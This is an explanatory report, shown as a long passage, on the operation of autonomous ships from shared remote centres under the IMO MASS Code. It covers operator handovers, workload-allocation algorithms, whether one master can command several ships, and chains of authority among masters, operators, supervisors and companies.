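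An operator who gets control immediately may not be ready to use it. II/8.7.4 gives operators ample time to understand the situation, but an override is for situations in which that time may have run out. Porathe describes a joystick with a button on top that suspends automatic operation and gives the operator manual control, but doubts that operators who rarely handle ships could steer one entirely by hand. Giving the ship a new heading and speed, or dragging its route on a chart, might be safer.

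*Foundation models on the bridge* covers the time between an alert and the operator's override. Its software proposes either one cautious manoeuvre, with a short reason, or nothing, and the operator can take over at any time. This is meant to give the operator more time to work out what is happening. It could help Vik with a newly delegated ship, provided the manoeuvre is cautious for that ship in that traffic.

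### A new watch or a new master

Remote operators who stand watches should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness before they take responsibility (II/14.2.2.3), and they should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre. The same applies to a master taking command (II/14.2.1.15). In both cases, the person leaving remains responsible during the briefing, because the person taking over becomes responsible only after understanding the ship.

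The Code attaches no such condition to delegating alerts. While Hansen concentrates on the *Alder*, only Vik is watching the *Birch*. Vik is effectively keeping its watch, but a company could call this delegation and skip the briefing. If the person who delegates the alerts is no longer watching the ship, the centre should treat the delegation as a change of watch, even if it lasts only half an hour.

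Handovers take longer when an operator has more ships. If each ship needs a five-minute briefing, handing over three ships takes 15 minutes and handing over six takes 30. With four-hour watches there are six handovers a day, so a six-ship desk needs two operators for three hours a day. By the end of the sixth briefing, the information about the first ship is 25 minutes old, so a final check of all the ships would be worthwhile before the outgoing operator leaves.

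Keeping operators familiar with the ships also adds work. If any of four operators may have to take any of six ships, the centre must keep 24 combinations of operator and ship up to date. When the *Alder* gets a new fallback state, the centre has to brief all four operators. This is a reason to limit delegation to colleagues who regularly work with the same ships, even though a larger pool looks more efficient in the staffing calculations.

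The time a person needs to take over depends on how closely they were following the ship. According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, a survey on conventional merchant ships put recovery time in minutes, including the walk to the controls. Porathe asks whether designers should plan for "six seconds or six minutes". Seconds may be enough for an officer who has followed the situation on the bridge, but not for a remote operator switching from another ship.

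A voyage may have several masters, but only one at a time (II/14.2.1.13 and II/14.2.1.14). Suppose the *Alder*'s master goes off duty at 02:30 and another master at the centre takes command. Hansen can keep steering throughout, but needs to know exactly when the new master's orders take effect. It would be better to delay the handover until the ship is clear of the fishing boats, because a master who takes command halfway through a manoeuvre becomes responsible for somebody else's plan.

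The provision on handing over command covers transfers to a centre, within a centre and between centres, but not from a centre to the ship. Transfers to the ship will happen, because the master has to be on board if any crew are. For example, a mooring party with a master might join the *Alder* outside a port. The general provision for ample time in II/8.7.4 does cover onboard crew, so the omission may just be careless drafting, but a company should include transfers to the ship in its procedure.

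II/14.2.1.15 also makes no exception for a master who suddenly falls ill. Nobody can then give the briefing, and the new master has to take over before there is time to become fully familiar. The only good preparation is to keep a second master reasonably up to date, which costs money even when nobody falls ill.

### What the next person needs to know

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This finding comes from mapping how people and systems work together and is not an accident rate.

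The review also distinguishes two kinds of standby operator. A backup operator evaluates the incoming navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits until the system signals that it needs help. As a backup operator, Vik would accept the *Birch* much more quickly because Vik would already have looked at its course and weather. But a backup operator has to monitor ships that may never need help, and could not easily do this for every ship in the centre.

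Porathe's idea of operator readiness levels would make such differences explicit. An operator would work different parts of a shift at different levels, each with a maximum response time. The ship's automation would adjust its behaviour to the expected response time. If an operator needs three minutes, for example, the automation should prompt the operator for a decision more than three minutes before it has to act.

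Planners could also mix demanding port entrances with calmer ocean passages. Delegation complicates this because operators may be on different levels. If Vik is on a three-minute level and accepts a ship from Hansen, who was on a 30-second level, the ship's automation must be given the new figure straight away. Porathe's 2023 paper presents the levels as a concept and reports no test of them.

The alarm screen that Porathe designed could also serve as a handover sheet, so Hansen would not have to dictate facts that the ship's computer stores. The screen would not include agreements between people, such as a promise over the radio to pass behind a fishing boat, so Hansen would have to add those in a spoken or typed note.

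A good briefing for the *Birch* might contain only three points: the wind is two metres per second below the limit and rising, the master wants the ship turned into the wind when it reaches the limit, and no other vessel is within three miles. Vik could repeat this back in a few seconds, which would expose a misheard ship name. Nobody appears to have tested how much of such a briefing an operator retains when several ships are handed over at the same time.

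### Software that assigns ships to operators

Someone also has to decide that Hansen has too much to do and that Vik is free. Hansen may be too busy to notice. A manager can make that decision, but only while watching the operators as closely as they watch the ships. Researchers have therefore looked at having software make it.

The idea of changing the division of tasks between people and machines during an operation is older than autonomous ships, and *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) reviews earlier work on it. Such changes make sense when an operator has several tasks and the workload swings between too low and too high, which describes a shared centre well. The change can start after a critical event, when performance falls below a threshold, or when sensors on the operator's body show signs of strain.

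Each trigger has a drawback. A fall in performance appears only after the operator has begun to make mistakes. Bodily signs such as a racing heart could come earlier, but they do not show which ship is causing them. A critical event is the easiest trigger to explain to operators, but it probably comes too late for an unhurried briefing.

Van den Broek and van der Waa (2022), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, applied the idea to ships in *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers*. They assumed that several operators would supervise many autonomous ships, which would need human help only in extreme and very rare situations. Their design depends on this assumption, which describes a much quieter centre than any operating today.

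Three kinds of support have been proposed for the operators. An algorithm would divide tasks among them according to their mental capacity. Continuous risk assessment would prompt an operator to recheck a ship before their understanding of it became too outdated. "Progressive disclosure" would show a little information at first and more when the operator needed it, because nobody could follow every ship in full.

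In *Dynamic Task Allocation Algorithms within Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control*, Brug, Van Der Waa and colleagues (2022) developed a task allocation algorithm that takes account of each operator's capacity and tries to balance the work among them. It looks for the best allocation using iterative deepening depth-first search, a standard method that explores possible choices to a limited depth, then starts again with a deeper limit.

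As a simplified example of the choice involved, suppose each operator can handle 100 points of workload. Hansen has the *Alder* at 70 points, the *Birch* at 25 and the *Cedar* at 20, a total of 115. Vik has 40 points from other ships. The aim is to keep the busiest operator's load as low as possible.

| Ships passed to Vik | Hansen | Vik | Vik, with 10 points for each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
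| None | 115 | 40 | 40 |
| *Cedar* | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| *Birch* | 90 | 65 | 75 |
| *Birch* and *Cedar* | 70 | 85 | 105 |

If handovers take no effort, the best choice is to pass both ships, because the busiest person then has 85 points. If Vik needs an extra 10 points of effort to get to know each ship, passing both would overload Vik, so the best choice is to pass only the *Birch*. An algorithm that ignored this effort would recommend too many handovers.

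*Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that weighs a person's mental load against the coordination needed to switch to a new division of tasks. The paper applies the model to one person working with one robot, where it sets how independently the robot should carry out each task. A centre with several operators and several ships has far more ways to divide the tasks, and people can disagree with the software and with each other.

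Brug and colleagues found in simulated experiments that their algorithm distributed complex operations effectively, judged by its computational performance and how it spread the workload. These results are useful, but they do not show that operators would notice more, respond sooner or have fewer accidents. The workload figures are also weak because they depend on a centre estimating in advance how much attention each ship will need. An estimate for a ship on a quiet night may be badly wrong in fog.

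TNO developed an automatic ship's crane as part of MOSES, a European research project on short-sea container shipping. The project ended in December 2023 with a demonstrator that could detect people and cars and move containers, according to TNO's *Autonomous detection and moving of containers optimises the European Short Sea Supply* (2023). It also built a 3D model of its surroundings that a remote operator could use to regain situational awareness.

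TNO designed the control centre for several operators to handle several loading operations at once, and developed its support system. Its announcement includes no results from trials with operators. Loading is also easier to hand over safely than navigation, because a crane can usually stop until its new operator takes over, while a ship in a narrow channel may not be able to.

Planning before the watch starts could leave such software to deal only with what the plan missed. Rizvanolli and John, of the German research centre Fraunhofer CML, have developed a framework for working out how many people a company needs on board and ashore, and when. If the schedule shows that the *Alder* will reach the fishing grounds at two in the morning, Vik can take the *Birch* at midnight and keep it for the whole watch.

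In those cases, it would be safer for the software to suggest a handover than to carry one out. If it moves the *Birch* to Vik's station by itself, it can send the ship to an empty desk, just as Hansen did. It could also move ships back and forth, because Hansen's load drops once the *Birch* leaves, and the algorithm may then send it back. A minimum time between moves would stop this, as would a rule against handovers during a manoeuvre unless one of the operators asks for one.

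## Can one person be master of several ships at once?

On the night watch in the earlier example, the *Alder*, the *Birch* and the *Cedar* share an operator, but each has its own master. Suppose that the *Cedar* now sails without a crew too, and that the centre wants to put all three ships under one master, Lind, who works ashore. The MASS Code neither allows this nor forbids it, although IMO settled most of the points around it:

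| Provision | Rule | What it means for Lind |
|---|---|---|
| II/8.7.3 | Every ship has a human master with the means to intervene | Lind needs working controls for all three ships |
| II/14.2.1.10 | The master is responsible for safe operation at all times, in every mode | Lind stays responsible for the *Alder* while dealing with the *Birch* |
| II/14.2.1.11 | The master may be on board or at a centre | Lind may work ashore |
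| II/14.2.1.12 | If crew or other persons are on board, the master should be there too | Lind can keep only ships with nobody on board |
| II/14.2.1.13 | A ship may have several masters in turn on one voyage | Lind can take a ship for part of its voyage |
| II/14.2.1.14 | A ship has only one master at a time | Nobody else can command Lind's ships meanwhile |

The last rule limits each ship to one master, but it doesn't limit how many ships one person can be master of.

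The Code's general aims support arguments on both sides. One objective is to avoid unintended barriers to new uses of the technology (I/1.3.4), which favours letting Lind be master of both ships. But a MASS should also be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be (II/6.2), and a conventional ship has its own master. Each flag State would have to decide for its own ship. Norway could accept Lind for the *Alder* while Denmark insisted on a separate master for the *Birch*.

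Some jobs belong to the master by name. The master should check and approve each voyage plan and every change to it before the navigation system uses it (III/16.4.1.1), and should get an alert when conditions call for departing from the plan (III/16.4.4). The master also has to help people in distress, using a plan written for that ship (III/21.2.2). Lind would have to do these jobs for three ships, and a storm that forced all three to change route would leave Lind with three plans to check at once.

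### How IMO left the question open

The idea that one person could be master of several ships has had some official support since April 2023, when a joint working group of IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees discussed it. According to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), the group "supported the view in principle" but left the committees to decide in what circumstances it could be allowed. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed with the group at its 107th session (MSC 107).

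The committees did not work out those conditions. When the joint group met again in May 2024, it agreed that a master can delegate certain tasks but not the master's overriding responsibility and authority, according to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024). Lind could therefore let an operator turn the *Birch* into the wind but would still be responsible for the result.

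In March 2025 Germany circulated a draft of its paper to seek support from other EU governments. The co-sponsors were the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, the transport workers' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. They pointed out that the draft Code had no provisions on shared masters and that nobody had discussed the conditions in detail. All of them, including the seafarers' bodies, proposed keeping existing manning principles for now and taking up the question in the experience-building phase, rather than banning the practice.

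The final version appears to be the paper that France and others submitted to MSC 110 in June 2025, since its summary closely matches the German draft. One view recorded in IMO's draft report of that session was that the question of shared masters should wait until after the Code is adopted. The committee sent the paper to its working group without adopting that view.

The working group at MSC 110 ran out of time to consider whether the Code needed rules on delegating the master's tasks. In May 2026 the committee agreed that the Code did not need separate provisions "at this stage". The committee adopted the Code at the same session, and IMO's report of the session contains no decision on shared masters. The support in principle from 2023 therefore still stands, with no conditions attached.

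Waiting for the experience-building phase makes sense only if some companies try shared masters during it. A company cannot report on a shared master unless a flag State allows one, and a cautious flag State may want to see reports before it agrees. IMO could resolve this by asking for supervised trials, with a second master on duty who can take over any of the ships.

### What a shared master would save

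Experienced officers are scarce. This is the obvious argument for letting one person command several ships, and it is part of the reason for both MEGURI 2040 and Seafar's pool of captains, but neither shows that one person can do it.

Moving masters ashore could even worsen the shortage if each commands only one ship at a time. A master at sea stays in command while asleep, so a ship whose masters spend half the year on leave needs two of them. A master ashore who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so keeping one on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people, before allowing for holidays. That is more than twice as many masters per ship as at sea. If each master on duty commands two ships, the figure falls to 2.1 per ship, and with three ships it falls to 1.4. On these assumptions, sharing saves masters only when each commands at least three ships at once.

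A company could avoid this by having shore masters live at the centre for weeks at a time, sleeping there on call. It would then need fewer masters without giving any of them several ships, though working ashore would lose much of its appeal. Letting masters sleep at home would be harder to reconcile with II/14.2.1.11, which places the master on board or at a centre. With shift work, masters would change often. IMO reported one view from the joint group's 2024 meeting that frequent changes of master at a centre could make it hard to exercise the master's authority, although ferries already change masters often.

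A second argument is that on routine ocean passages, a ship should need its master even less often than its operator. Suppose each of Lind's ships needs its master 1% of the time, or about 1.7 hours a week. If these times are independent, two or more ships will need Lind at once for about 2.6 hours a year.

One counterargument is that the hours when two ships need the master at once matter more than the rest of the year combined. Officers call the master when something is going wrong, so an overlap probably means that two ships are in difficulty. Ships on the same route may also meet the same storm. The argument that overlaps are rare is therefore reasonable for three ships in different oceans but weak for three ships crossing the Skagerrak.

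Sharing a master could also make decisions quicker. When two masters want the same operator at once, neither can decide for the other's ship, but Lind would know about both problems and could choose between them. However, a master's overriding authority, which the company's safety system should preserve (II/11.2.3.5), exists so that one person can put the safety of the ship first, and Lind cannot do that for three ships at once. An owner whose ship had to wait for a competitor's might reasonably object, so sharing a master looks easier to defend when one company owns all the ships.

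### Attention, emergencies and blame

In the Trondheim experiment, people acting as operators did worse with three ferries than with one. Critics of shared masters can cite this result, but a master does not normally keep the watch. A shared master with a separate operator for each ship would be in much the same position as a master at sea who leaves the watch to an officer.

The danger is greater if the centre shares both operators and masters between ships. If Hansen watches all three ships and Lind commands the same three, nobody in the chain of command has only the *Alder* to think about. A company that wants to share masters should probably begin with one operator per ship, and a company that already shares operators should keep a separate master for each ship. Otherwise the master, who is supposed to notice when the operator is overloaded, may be overloaded by the same events.

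It is harder to say whether one master could handle emergencies on two ships at once. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control (II/13.4.3). The marked-up text in Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) suggests that a stricter earlier draft required the master and other operators to operate the ship until the emergency was over. Lind could hardly have done that for two ships at once. Under the adopted wording, Lind could claim to be able to take control of either ship, but it is difficult to see how one person could be dedicated to both.

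The natural remedy is a standby master who follows all three ships closely enough to take command of one at short notice, though this uses up some of the saving. A standby who serves several shared masters would cost less but would know each ship less well.

IMO noted calls at MSC 110 for careful work on liability for highly autonomous ships. At MSC 111, according to IMO, one state raised the possibility of strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault. If the shipowner bore that liability, victims could obtain compensation more easily, but the master could still be prosecuted or lose their certificate.

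Suppose the *Alder* runs aground while Lind is dealing with a fire on the *Birch*. Lind is responsible for the *Alder* "at all times", including the ten minutes when nobody could reasonably have watched both ships. Lind's best defence would be that the company had assigned too many ships to one person. Investigators would need the *Birch*'s records as well as the *Alder*'s to test that defence.

A ship's logged data should give a complete record of its operations, including remote ones (II/9.10.4), and should be available to its own Administration and to marine investigators on request (II/9.10.5). Investigators of an accident involving the *Alder* might still have trouble getting records of the *Birch*, which flies another flag and was not involved. A centre with shared masters should therefore keep one log of which ship each master was attending to and when, and the flag States should agree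 beforehand that investigators may see all of it.

### Does the law of the sea require a master for each ship?

The strongest legal objection comes from article 94 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which requires flag States to take measures for safety at sea. Under paragraph 4(b), these include ensuring that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications". IMO accepts in the preamble to the MASS Code that the Code and the use of MASS must conform to UNCLOS, so a flag State cannot treat the Code's silence as permission to ignore article 94.

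Read literally, the article does not rule Lind out. Each ship would be in the charge of a master, though the same person would be master of them all. The wording does not require a different person for each ship, or even require the master to be on board.

The words "in the charge of" are more of a problem. They suggest someone who can direct the ship, and a master who has no time for the *Alder* is arguably only formally in charge of it. The governments that negotiated UNCLOS also had crewed ships in mind, so they had no reason to rule out a master with three ships. On this reading, whether a shared master is lawful depends on how many ships there are, what they are doing and who else is on duty, and IMO has yet to work out those conditions.

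IMO's future work could affect the answer. Under article 94(5), flag States must conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices when they take these measures. A mandatory code that allowed shared masters under stated conditions would give a flag State a good argument that it was complying, while a voluntary code with no provision on the subject gives it very little support.

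Paragraph 2(b) also causes difficulty because it requires a flag State to assume jurisdiction over each of its ships and that ship's master, officers and crew. If Lind's ships keep their present flags, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands would all have jurisdiction over the same person, who may be in a fourth country. IMO's legal committee has said that a centre outside the flag State will need arrangements between the two governments, according to IMO's account of the joint group's 2024 meeting. A company would avoid much of this by sharing a master only among ships with the same flag.

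### Why the master must be where the people are

II/14.2.1.12 restricts the sharing of masters more than any of these arguments does. Under this rule, the master should be physically on board to ensure the safety of personnel and operations if there are "crew or persons on board". This covers all passengers, including those who have nothing to do with running the ship.

Most of today's shared centres serve ships with crews, so few cargo ships could have a shared master ashore, and IMO will have little experience to learn from.

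Aly Elsayed, a captain writing in the Nautical Institute's magazine while IMO was drafting the Code, argued for such a rule. Elsayed reasons that help cannot arrive at once in an emergency far from land, so somebody competent has to be on board. In *MASS*, Elsayed adds that people on a ship are alert to danger because they want to stay alive, and that data links are not yet reliable enough to replace a master on board.

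The point about self-preservation is somewhat persuasive, but it is the weakest of the three. Fear can also make people decide badly, and a rested master ashore may think more clearly than an exhausted one in a storm. Elsayed acknowledges that the effect needs more research. The point about data links is much stronger, because a master ashore who loses the connection cannot help the people on board.

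One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, challenged the rule at MSC 110. IMO recorded one view that the rule would probably prevent companies from fully exploring what autonomous ships could do. The opposing view was that MSC 108 had already agreed that the master must be with the people on board, to keep them safe and to exercise overriding authority. The committee did not support One Sea's proposal.

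At that point the rule was still in square brackets, which IMO uses to mark text that is not yet agreed. The brackets had been removed by February 2026, when Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS reviewed the draft, and the adopted Code includes the rule. It has no exception for short visits, and three visits to Lind's ships show why that matters.

#### A pilot boards the *Alder*

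The *Alder* reaches the Danish coast at half past five, and a pilot comes aboard to guide it into port. The Code's definition of third parties includes pilots (I/4.40), so the pilot is not crew but is still a person on board. On a literal reading of the Code, the ship now also needs a master on board.

Lind cannot go aboard the *Alder*, because Lind would then be neither on board the other two ships nor, probably, at a centre approved to operate them. The best solution is for another master to come out in the pilot boat and take command of the *Alder*, leaving Lind with the *Birch* and the *Cedar*. II/14.2.1.13 allows this change during a voyage.

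The extra staffing is manageable. Suppose each of the three ships makes two port calls a week, with three hours of pilotage on the way in and three on the way out. The visiting master is then needed for 36 hours a week. If each call also includes 12 hours in port with dockers or inspectors on board, the total rises to 108 hours, or 2.7 full-time jobs, provided that no two calls overlap. On the earlier figures, sharing Lind's post among three ships saves 8.4 jobs.

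Two other solutions would avoid sending a master. Where local law allows it, the pilot could advise from ashore, and nobody would need to board. Or the flag and coastal States could agree to an exemption, which Elsayed would accept near the coast if the States have quantified the risks and rescuers are close by. A ship near a pilot station could meet those conditions. But since the Code has no exemption procedure for this rule, the company should get the agreement in writing before the pilot arrives.

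#### A repair team visits the *Birch*

A generator fails on the *Birch* in open water, and three technicians board it for six hours. They are also persons on board, and the case for having a master with them is much stronger here. If a fire starts in the engine room while Lind is busy with the *Cedar*, somebody has to be certain that all three technicians are out before anyone floods the compartment with fire-extinguishing gas, which can suffocate people.

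The Code provides for isolating such a system before people enter and for warnings on board before it operates (III/20.2.5). A master on board can also count the team in person, while Lind would have to rely on cameras and on three frightened people answering the radio. The company should send a master with the team or bring the ship into port before starting the repair.

A master's qualifications alone do not seem enough for one of the technicians to act as master. A technician who once commanded a tanker may know nothing about the *Birch*'s controls, and would have to stop repairing the generator to command the ship. The joint group discussed a similar question in 2024, about ships that lose contact with a master ashore. IMO recorded the suggestion that a person on board with a master's qualifications could take over the master's tasks until the connection returned, and the reply that qualifications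 alone would not be enough.

#### The *Cedar* rescues four people

The *Cedar* then comes across a life raft with four people in it. Lind has a duty to help them if the ship can do so safely, and at MSC 110 IMO recorded the view that autonomous ships should not be exempt from that duty. The rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew (III/21.2.3). When the first survivor climbs aboard, the *Cedar* stops complying with II/14.2.1.12, because it has a person on board and no master.

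Nobody would leave the survivors in the water for that reason. SOLAS and UNCLOS make rescue a binding duty, while the MASS Code is voluntary. IMO also seems to have expected this situation, because under the Code people taken on board should have a safe place to stay and a way to communicate with a remote operations centre (III/21.2.4). The Code would be clearer with an explicit exception for rescued people, lasting until a master can reach the ship or the survivors can leave it.

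Until then, four cold and possibly injured people are on an unfamiliar ship, and Lind is the only master they can talk to. Lind may have to direct them to shelter, find out who needs a doctor and arrange where to land them, which could take the rest of the night. The *Alder* already has the master who came out with the pilot, but Lind still commands the *Birch*, whose generator is broken. A flag State that approves a shared master should ask beforehand who would take command of the *Birch* in this situation.

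## Who decides when master, operators, crew and company disagree?

On any one ship, the master has the final say on safety. That settles most disputes on a conventional ship, where everyone on board answers to the same master. At a shared centre, an operator may take orders from three masters and a supervisor, while working for a company that owns none of the ships. The MASS Code has no rule for choosing between two masters who want the same operator at the same time.

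Initially, Hansen supervises three ships on the night watch. Each ship has its own master, but only the *Cedar*'s master is on board. A supervisor, Dahl, is in charge of the room.

### Who can give orders to whom

IMO calls for "clear lines of authority and responsibility" between onboard crew and remote operators, both for manning (II/14.2.1.6) and for shared watches (II/14.3.3). Neither provision specifies who gives the orders, so companies have to work out much of the chain of command themselves.

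| Line of authority | What it covers | What the Code provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master to remote operators | Safe operation of the master's own ship | The master is responsible at all times (II/14.2.1.10) | Whose order comes first when an operator serves several masters |
| Remote operators and onboard crew | Shared watches, machinery, emergencies | The lines should be clear | Which of them directs the other |
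| Supervisor to operators | Who works on which ship, breaks, replacements | No such post | Whether a master can object |
| Company to all of them | Procedures, staffing, equipment | The company should document how it divides tasks with the centre and the ship (II/5.7.2) | How the procedures of several companies fit together |

The master's overriding authority limits the last line. The Code recommends only that a company consider maintaining this principle when it writes its safety management system (II/11.2.3.5). Binding law is firmer. Under the ISM Code, the master has overriding authority over decisions on safety and pollution, and may ask the company for help. Under SOLAS regulation V/34-1, neither the owner, the company nor "any other person", presumably including Dahl, may prevent the master from carrying out a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for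 safety at sea.

None of these rules ranks one ship above another, even if one is larger or carries more valuable cargo. Overriding authority places the *Alder*'s master above its owner on safety, but gives that master no power over the *Birch*. If both masters give Hansen safety orders, both orders are valid, and somebody else has to decide how to use Hansen's time. That person is allocating staff and does not command either ship.

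Whoever receives an order also has to understand it. The SOLAS rules on a ship's working language should extend to the centre and its operators (II/14.5.2). Three ships may have three working languages, so a company that wants to share operators should first agree on one language with the other owners.

### Two ways to manage a centre

The company responsible for a ship under the ISM Code can run the centre itself. In that case, it extends the ship's safety management system to the centre, and the flag State checks the centre as part of the company's ISM certification (II/5.7.4). If the same company employs the master, the operators and the supervisor, any dispute reaches a manager who can settle it for all of them.

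The company can instead hire a remote operation management (ROM) company, which runs one or more centres under its own safety management system if the flag State is satisfied with the arrangement (II/11.3). The ROM company needs a document of compliance for itself and a management certificate for each centre. This copies the ISM arrangement, in which a company has one document and each of its ships has a certificate. The ROM company's system supplements the ship's system, which stays in force.

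*Regulatory Approach to Remote Operator and Remote Operations Center* (Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska, 2024) describes a concept that Belgium presented to an IMO working group, in which a flag State would inspect and control any centre it had authorised to operate its ships, even one in another country. The group recognised that flag States and host States would both need new expertise for this.

A ROM company seems the better choice for a shared centre. If three shipping companies ran the room jointly, each would have to implement its own safety system there, and Hansen would work under three sets of procedures. A ROM company can write one set, but it still has to make that set fit the systems of all three ships and satisfy three flag States. II/11.3 has no provision for one flag State to accept a document another has issued.

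#### Where the contract can leave a gap

The shipping association BIMCO has published AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard contract for outside managers of remotely controlled and autonomous ships. BIMCO's *AUTOSHIPMAN now available* (2024) explains that the contract lets a ship change its mode of operation during a voyage, which local law may require when the ship enters a port or territorial waters.

According to Haynes Boone's *AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 and certification for autonomous vessel in the UK*, the contract has a box for naming who provides and manages the centre, and its definition of "Crew" includes the centre's operators as well as the seafarers on board. In the Code, "onboard crew" means only people physically on the ship. Companies that use both documents could easily mean different people by "crew".

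Suppose the *Cedar*'s owner and a ROM company agree that "the crew" will deal with bilge alarms, which warn of water collecting at the bottom of the ship. The owner means the operators ashore and lets everyone on board sleep. The ROM company thinks it means the people on board, so it instructs its operators only to telephone the ship. When an alarm sounds, Hansen, one of the operators, calls and nobody answers. Hansen could start a pump from the desk but has no instruction to do so. The water keeps rising even though both companies have followed their own procedures.

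Documenting the division of tasks under II/5.7.2 should expose this kind of misunderstanding, provided both companies work from the same document. IMO also expects the ROC certificate to establish how the two safety systems relate (II/11.3.1), but the model certificate has no entry for this. The companies could attach the same list to both safety systems. For each task, it would state who acts, who takes over if that person doesn't respond, how long to wait, and which system prevails if the two conflict.

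The contract also needs to prevent fees and payment disputes from influencing urgent decisions. If the ROM company charges extra for steering by hand, the master should not need the owner's approval before asking for it. A ROM company in a dispute over unpaid fees should have to keep operating a ship until it is safely in port or another centre has taken over.

### Who supervises whom in Britain and Europe

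Two official descriptions of the jobs in a remote operation centre disagree on who is most senior. One is the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), a voluntary scheme that covers operators who keep watches. The other is *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study known as CMOROC, which the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) based its roles on an analysis of tasks on a container feeder, a ferry and a bulk carrier.

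| | UK pilot framework | CMOROC |
|---|---|---|
| Manages the centre | Remote Operator (M), the management grade | Remote Fleet Supervisor |
| Commands a ship with no crew | A Remote Operator (M) acting as master | The fleet supervisor, who does not have the title of master |
| Monitors navigation | Remote Operator (O), the operational grade | Remote Navigator |
| Looks after the engines | No remote role yet; operators can ask engineers for help | Remote Senior Engineer and Remote Engineer |

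The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) keeps the traditional chain of command. A lower-grade operator can be the officer of the watch but not master. A higher-grade operator can be master, and then has overriding authority for the vessel.

The higher grade also covers managing the centre. In the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables*, its skills include assigning staff, prioritising tasks, preparing standing orders and scheduling transfers of control. This works well for one ship, but at a centre with three ships, all three masters may hold the higher grade, and the framework does not specify which of them manages the centre. If the *Alder*'s master managed it, that person would decide whether Hansen should help the *Alder* or the *Birch*. The supervisor on duty should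 therefore not also be master of any of the ships.

Jung and colleagues avoid this rivalry by putting one person in charge of the whole fleet. They use a standard management chart that separates who carries out each task from who is accountable for the result. The fleet supervisor is accountable for navigation, cargo, maintenance and emergencies, while the senior navigator carries out much of that work. The senior engineer both runs the engines and is accountable for them. With no crew on board, the smallest possible shift is four people: the supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator.

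The line of authority from the company to the centre is less developed. *CMOROC Appendix D* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) makes the senior navigator accountable for organising the centre and allocating its tasks. The shipping company's management appears there only as an interface, with no role in settling disputes.

CMOROC came more than two years before the Code, and parts of its structure no longer fit it. Under the Code, every ship should have a master, so a fleet supervisor would have to either be master of all the ships, which raises the problems of a shared master, or work alongside a separate master for each.

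Jung and colleagues expect ships with a crew to have a master on board, but they make the centre "completely responsible" for operations while it controls the ship remotely. The crew become responsible only for what they take over. Under II/14.2.1.10, however, the master is responsible in every mode. Jung and colleagues would also have the senior engineer ashore give orders to an engineer on board, bypassing the master. That may be efficient for routine work, but an order to stop a pump can affect the whole ship, so the company should make sure that the master knows about such orders and can cancel them.

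The idea of a fleet supervisor who allocates staff between ships is still useful, but neither document explains what happens when a master objects to the allocation.

### Two masters need the same operator

Suppose Vik is off sick and Hansen is the only navigator on duty. The *Alder*'s master orders Hansen to steer past the fishing boats by hand. A minute later, the *Birch*'s master orders Hansen to turn that ship into the wind.

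Under the Code, the *Alder*'s master can't order the *Birch* to wait, and the *Birch*'s master can't take the *Alder*'s controls away from Hansen. But each master should have the means to intervene (II/8.7.3), so the *Birch*'s master could personally turn the ship from another task station. This requires a free station and a master who has practised using it. A centre whose masters work ashore should keep at least one station free for them.

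If no station is free, the companies' procedures have to determine who gets Hansen. Dahl should decide, on safety grounds alone, and all three owners should agree in advance that their ship may sometimes come second. Without that agreement, the *Birch*'s owner could accuse Dahl of favouring a competitor. Dahl may also be out of the room, so Hansen needs a default rule and an assurance that the company will not punish an honest choice between two valid orders.

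The *Birch*'s master still commands the ship after losing the argument, and can order it to slow down or anchor before the wind reaches the limit, if the systems on board can do this without Hansen. Overriding authority is useful in practice at a shared centre because it lets the master stop depending on an operator, even though it cannot provide another one.

It is debatable whether Dahl would breach SOLAS V/34-1 by giving Hansen to the *Alder*. Dahl has not forbidden the *Birch*'s master to do anything, but if only Hansen can carry out the master's order to turn, refusing to release Hansen has much the same effect as forbidding the turn. Dahl cannot satisfy both masters, so it would be harsh to treat the choice as the breach. The stronger complaint would be against whoever decided one navigator was enough for the night.

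A reserve navigator would prevent most such conflicts. For four ferries that dock at the same time, Jung and colleagues plan for one senior navigator per ferry and another as a replacement. This is expensive, but it protects the masters better than a rule about which ship must wait.

### A supervisor reassigns an operator

On another night, the *Birch* is in rough weather and its master wants Hansen to stay with the ship. But Dahl decides to move Hansen to the *Cedar* and give the *Birch* to Vik.

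Dahl may have a good reason. Hansen might be exhausted, and the Code's manning principles include avoiding fatigue among remote operators. The *Cedar* might also need someone who knows its engine controls. But Dahl may only want to please the *Cedar*'s owner, a bigger customer.

The Code does not address whether the master can refuse the move, but it does give the master good grounds for delaying it. A change of watch needs a proper briefing (II/14.2.2.3), so Dahl should not move Hansen before briefing Vik. The centre must also still meet the *Birch*'s manning document after the move.

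The master seems to have authority over whether the *Birch* is safe with the proposed staff, but not over which employee sits at the desk. If the master merely prefers Hansen, Dahl's decision should stand. If Vik has never operated the *Birch*, or nobody is replacing Hansen, the objection is about safety and Dahl should normally give way.

An absolute veto would go too far. With three masters, each could keep a favourite operator and prevent Dahl from responding to an emergency. The companies could adopt a rule along these lines:

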